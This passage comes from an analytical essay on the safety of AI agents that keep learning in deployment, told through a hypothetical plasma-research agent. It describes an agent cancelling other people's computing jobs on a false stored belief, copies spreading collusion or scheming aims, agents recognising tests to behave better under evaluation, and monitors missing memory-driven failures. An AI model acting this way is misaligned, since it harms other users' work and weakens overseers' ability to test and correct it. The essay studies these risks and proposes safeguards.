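In the essay's second pathway, a conflict between goals leads an agent to reconsider them, and it stores its conclusion. A chatbot without a memory would lose that conclusion when the chat ended. The laboratory might tell the plasma agent to finish by the end of the month, check every result and leave half the processors free for other groups. If the agent can't do all three, it has to decide which matters most. It might write "accuracy comes first" in its notebook, and later sessions would start from that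 decision.

In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how such decisions could lead to much broader aims. In this process, an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader value. Ngo's main human example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with a single concern for welfare. An AI that valued curiosity, resources and access to tools might combine these into a desire for power over the world. An AI that valued human morality and cooperation with other AIs might instead develop a general benevolence towards others.

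Ngo sees the process as a balance between simplicity and conservatism, meaning keeping the values and goals one already has. This view gives several reasons to doubt that AIs would take the process very far. People seldom try to derive their taste in food from one principle, and even in ethics few become strict utilitarians. Large networks have more room for complicated values than human brains do, so they may have less need to simplify. A very simple aim would also seem alien to an agent with ordinary values, so a conservative agent would hesitate to adopt it.

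Training can also narrow an agent's values, a process Ngo calls value concretization. An AI that valued resources in general might end up valuing only money if it trained only on tasks where money was the sole resource. Three weeks of plasma work could similarly make an agent's aims more specific. Ngo thinks this process might work against deception. If an AI behaves well only to serve a hidden goal, and that goal rarely affects what it does, training may favour the simpler arrangement in which the AI just wants to behave well.

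The weakest step in this pathway is the move from settling one conflict to adopting a broad new aim. Deciding that accuracy matters more than speed is an ordinary part of following instructions. Questioning why it should follow the laboratory's instructions at all is a much bigger step for an agent. The essay suggests several possible causes. Developers may ask for such questioning, as Anthropic does when it says it hopes Claude will reach values it endorses after careful reflection. An agent may face a situation in which nobody knows what people would want. It may also change its mind about a basic question, as the philosopher Derek Parfit did when he concluded that personal identity matters less than most people think. He argued that it therefore makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people's.

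So far the case for this pathway rests on argument. When Ngo wrote, the closest thing to an example in AI was grokking, in which a network that seems to have stopped improving suddenly generalises much better after further training. Grokking changes how well a network solves a task, so it provides little evidence about what an agent would do with conflicting aims. A direct test would let an agent with such aims work and reflect for weeks, then give it unrelated tasks and see which aims it pursued in them. Researchers do not seem to have done this yet.

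### Beliefs that change what a value requires

An agent's behavior can also change while its weights and values stay the same. Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that an agent with lasting memory will accumulate new beliefs, and that these can change what its values lead it to do.

For example, suppose the plasma agent respects other people's work and would never knowingly interfere with it. On day eight it notices some large jobs on the shared computers, decides from their names that they are abandoned tests, and writes this in its notebook. From then on, it cancels similar jobs whenever it needs processors. It still respects other people's work, but it mistakes some of their jobs for abandoned tests.

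This requires only that the agent store a belief and act on it before anyone corrects it. The belief may even be true. If the agent discovered that the laboratory's director had lied to it about the project, it might reasonably follow instructions less readily from then on. Such beliefs might also turn a well-behaved agent into one that schemes, but Herd's argument shows only that this is possible.

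There is good evidence that text in an agent's memory can affect its conduct. Shao and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of software repairs and write down the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code before the repairs, but only 54.4 percent with its strategies in the context window. The share of requests that led to successful attacks rose less, from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The notes may simply have led the model to treat every request as a programming task to complete.

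In another test, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models manually written records of what had worked in the past. One record showed that a medical assistant had received good feedback for being reassuring. When a user reported a gunshot wound, a model given this record reassured the user and suggested deep breathing. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the misleading records in more than 60 percent of the 40 cases. Real records would probably mislead models less often, because the researchers designed these to favour the wrong action.

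Even a harmless preference can spread beyond the situation it came from. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put preferences such as thrift or impatience into the memories of eight models, then gave the models work where those preferences did not apply. The models chose worse settings for their tools 38 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 12 percent with neutral memories. The researchers had refined the scenarios to expose the problem, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. But the plasma agent could easily make the same mistake, for example by using too coarse a grid for the final check because the laboratory once asked it to save money on rough early tests.

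Experience can even undo habits that a developer trained into the model. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had models solve mathematics problems with or without a programming tool. The tool cost more to use but helped with hard problems. The models first built up a history of easy problems, which they could usually solve without the tool, and then faced hard ones.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before and after five rounds | Accuracy on hard problems, before and after |
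|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained by preference pairs to use the tool | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained by GRPO to use the tool | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

Han and colleagues describe this as a loss of alignment. But an agent that wants correct answers at low cost could reasonably conclude from a run of easy problems that the tool is a waste of money. That conclusion is wrong for hard problems, but the agent's aim has not changed. Herd describes this kind of change, and correcting the history might be enough to reverse it.

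### Aims that spread between copies

Many copies of one agent can work on a project together, and a shared notebook saves each copy from rediscovering what the others have learned. The essay's third pathway begins when one copy writes down a bad aim or trains it into weights that all of them use. Other copies then adopt the aim and pass it on. Agents that work together on code already share instruction files.

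A rare fault in one copy could therefore affect them all. Suppose each session has a one in 1,000 chance of adding a harmful aim to the notebook. If 20 copies each run three sessions a day for 21 days, there are 1,260 sessions, and the chance that at least one adds such an aim is

1 − 0.999¹²⁶⁰ ≈ 72%

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* warns that updates to long-term memory could turn an AI that schemes only occasionally into one that schemes consistently. Its author, Alex Mallen, also suggests that dangerous aims might spread more than others, because a copy that wants long-term influence has a motive to give later copies the same aim, unlike a copy that only wants to fix a bug.

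The calculation's biggest weakness is that it doesn't address whether the other copies would adopt the aim. A copy that reads "get more processors at any cost" could ignore the line or report it. A commenter on *The case for countermeasures* expected selection among text memories to be weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning. The commenter thought a notebook was very unlikely to produce a desire for power if the original training had not, but acknowledged that this argument is weaker if a developer worked hard to prevent scheming during training and did nothing about it during use.

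Chatbot personas have already spread through text in a similar way, though only with help from people who chose to pass them on. The essay cites reports that certain personas persuaded users to invoke them in many other chats and to post text online that would help others do the same.

Han and colleagues tested whether a behaviour could spread through a shared history. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B repeatedly chose whether to collude, and after each round they all saw what the others had done. In one version, collusion succeeded if at least four copies took part. Each colluder's capital was then multiplied by 1.2, but if too few took part it was multiplied by 0.8. The capital of a copy that stayed out did not change. If p is the probability that collusion succeeds, a colluder's capital is multiplied on average by

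1.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 + 0.4p

This is more than 1 when p is above one half. GRPO training against collusion reduced the initial rate of collusion from 76.8 to 35.7 percent, but the rate rose again over the next rounds where collusion was easy. Where collusion required six or all eight copies, early failures discouraged it.

The experiment shows a behaviour spreading and overcoming earlier training, but not a goal spreading. Each copy had the same payoffs throughout, and seeing others succeed gave it reason to think p was high. The game also lasted only three rounds. The evidence for the third pathway would be stronger if copies that had learned to collude kept colluding in a new game where doing so no longer increased their payoffs.

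### Drexler's case for separating learning from acting

All three pathways assume that the system doing the work also does the learning. Eric Drexler, who studies future technologies, thinks this assumption comes from treating AI systems like people. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, he distinguishes the ability to learn from the ability to do things. A child may learn quickly but have few skills, while an expert with a severe memory disorder may be highly skilled but learn nothing new. Developers can separate these abilities by collecting data from many systems, filtering it, training a new model on it, and testing that model before deploying it.

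*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) adds that learning doesn't require a self that wants to survive. Evolution shaped animals through survival and reproduction, whereas training selects weights that do well on tasks, and a model's own survival is normally not part of the objective. Drexler's example is fleet learning, in which many copies of a system receive the same updates, based on their combined experience. Knowledge carries over from one version to the next without any single agent having to persist.

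This is a good reason not to expect a survival drive just because an agent learns mathematics. Drexler accepts that reinforcement learning, imitation of human behaviour, designs that maintain goals or economic pressure could all produce such drives. His argument also doesn't rule out a persistent aim other than survival, such as collecting processors. Fleet learning sends the same update to every copy, so if an unwanted aim got past the filters and tests, it would reach them all at once.

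Separation also has drawbacks for a project like the plasma one. A pool of data from thousands of ordinary jobs would contain almost nothing about the new mathematics, so the laboratory would have to train on the agent's own logs. The agent could not use the result until filtering and testing were finished. If it needs what it learned on Monday to choose Tuesday's experiment, a delay of several days would slow the whole project.

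### Safeguards for the three designs

The laboratory could store the new skill in the agent's own weights, in a temporary adapter or in a separate specialist model. Lasting changes to the agent's own weights need the most protection, because an unwanted aim could affect everything it does. One option is to penalise movement away from the original model:

training loss = task error + β × KL

Here KL measures how far the model's predictions diverge from the original model's, and a larger β penalizes that divergence more. Elcock and colleagues tested this penalty on two of their models, using training by imitation. As β rose from 0 to 0.5, the average shift in the models' measured behaviour fell from 4.68 to 2.29 percentage points. But the penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones, and the new mathematics may require a large change. The laboratory could apply the penalty only to prompts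 unrelated to plasma, but it might then miss an aim that appeared only in plasma work.

Another option is to leave out the training examples that do the most damage. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that training on examples with very large gradients, which change the weights most, left a model's safety easier to disrupt than training on examples with moderate gradients. However, large gradients often come from material the model predicts poorly, so on this project the filter might remove the very examples that teach the new mathematics.

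The laboratory could also repeat the model's character training, which teaches the values and manner its developer wants. The essay suggests adding a small amount each day before the agent returns to work, and expresses cautious optimism that such training will become harder to undo. But the repeated training could undo other lessons. O'Neill and colleagues found that even twenty small updates made many earlier facts hard to retrieve, so twenty evenings of character training might make the plasma mathematics hard to retrieve too.

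With a temporary adapter, the laboratory can discard everything the agent learned in its weights when the project ends. This limits how long a new aim can last, but the agent can still act on it during the three weeks. The aim may also survive in the notebook, if the agent wrote it down there. Discarding the adapter means that the next plasma project has to repeat the training. If the laboratory keeps the adapter, it keeps any unwanted aim along with the skill, since nobody has a reliable way to remove one and leave the other.

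The specialist model comes closest to Drexler's separation. The laboratory can train it on problems in the new mathematics, rewarding it for correct answers but not for finishing the project. The agent that plans the work and controls the computers can keep its original weights. Training then gives the specialist little reward for learning about processors or how to get around people. But the planning agent may not know when to consult the specialist, and the laboratory has to judge advice it may not understand. If an agent learns to use the mathematics well through long practice at the whole job, this design gives up some of that ability.

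All three designs also need readable notes, so that the laboratory can find and delete harmful lines. Readable notes let a monitor see what the agent chose to keep, which may reveal more about its aims than a single answer does. But some harmful lines, such as "these jobs are abandoned tests", look like ordinary facts.

*DriftGuard* (2026) reports that safety detectors that check only a model's instructions or replies largely miss failures that come from stored memories. A more direct test is to run the agent again without a suspect memory and see whether it still does the same thing. Testing every memory this way would take too long, so *DriftGuard* aims to identify the responsible memory without reruns during live use. An agent can also copy its notes more easily than its weights, so if all its aims were in text files, it could start new copies of itself without stealing a model.

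Keeping all learning in text would also limit the agent to skills that text can convey. According to the essay, readable and limited updates may be enough for most jobs, but the hardest research might need less restricted changes to the weights. A laboratory might therefore have to give up its clearest safeguard on the projects where an agent most needs to learn.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

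Developers usually test a model, freeze it and release the same model they tested. Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how this approach fails for an imaginary programming assistant that learns from its users. Security researchers with good reasons teach it more about attacks. When it refuses a request, users often object, and most of them have legitimate purposes, so it learns to refuse less. Nobody set out to corrupt the assistant, but after six months the original safety report no longer describes it accurately.

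A laboratory that tests the agent after every update needs to compare each version with the original model as well as with the previous version. Suppose the laboratory allows the rate at which the agent refuses harmful requests to change by up to one percentage point a night. If it compares each version only with the previous night's, the rate could drift by 21 points in three weeks without the agent ever failing the test. Even with both comparisons, an average can hide a serious problem, because a single new aim could matter a great deal while leaving most of the test scores unchanged.

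An agent that learns from every exchange may learn to recognise tests and behave better during them, so the laboratory should run tests on a copy and discard whatever that copy learns. Memory also makes testing difficult, because an agent's conduct on day nineteen may depend on a chain of notes that began on day three. According to the essay, testers would find it hard to build a realistic chain of that kind in advance. The laboratory can copy the real notebook on day nineteen, but by then the agent has been at work for almost three weeks.

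Researchers could look inside the network instead. Elcock and colleagues found that changes in behaviour often correlated, by up to 0.95, with changes in the internal directions that represent ideas such as refusal or power-seeking. Oxford Martin AIGI hopes such checks could one day run on every batch of updates and detect damage before it affects behaviour. It also proposes logging what a system learned and separating the parts that store safe behaviour from the parts that learn, but considers none of these ideas fully developed.

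Some systems leave no time for tests. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes software that trains an agent on its live conversations without interrupting its service, and warns that misleading corrections or malicious instructions could poison the model. Competition may push other developers to cut testing time too. *Era of continual learning* points out that Anthropic used its model Mythos internally for about four months before releasing it publicly. If models learned mainly from use, such a delay would give a competitor four months of extra learning.

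According to the essay, AI companies will probably keep their least restricted learning agents mostly in-house and release tested snapshots to the public. The plasma laboratory could do the same by letting one copy learn every night while a tested version controls the shared computers. If a full set of tests took three days, the working agent could receive at most seven updates during the project instead of 21, and even its newest lessons would be three days old.
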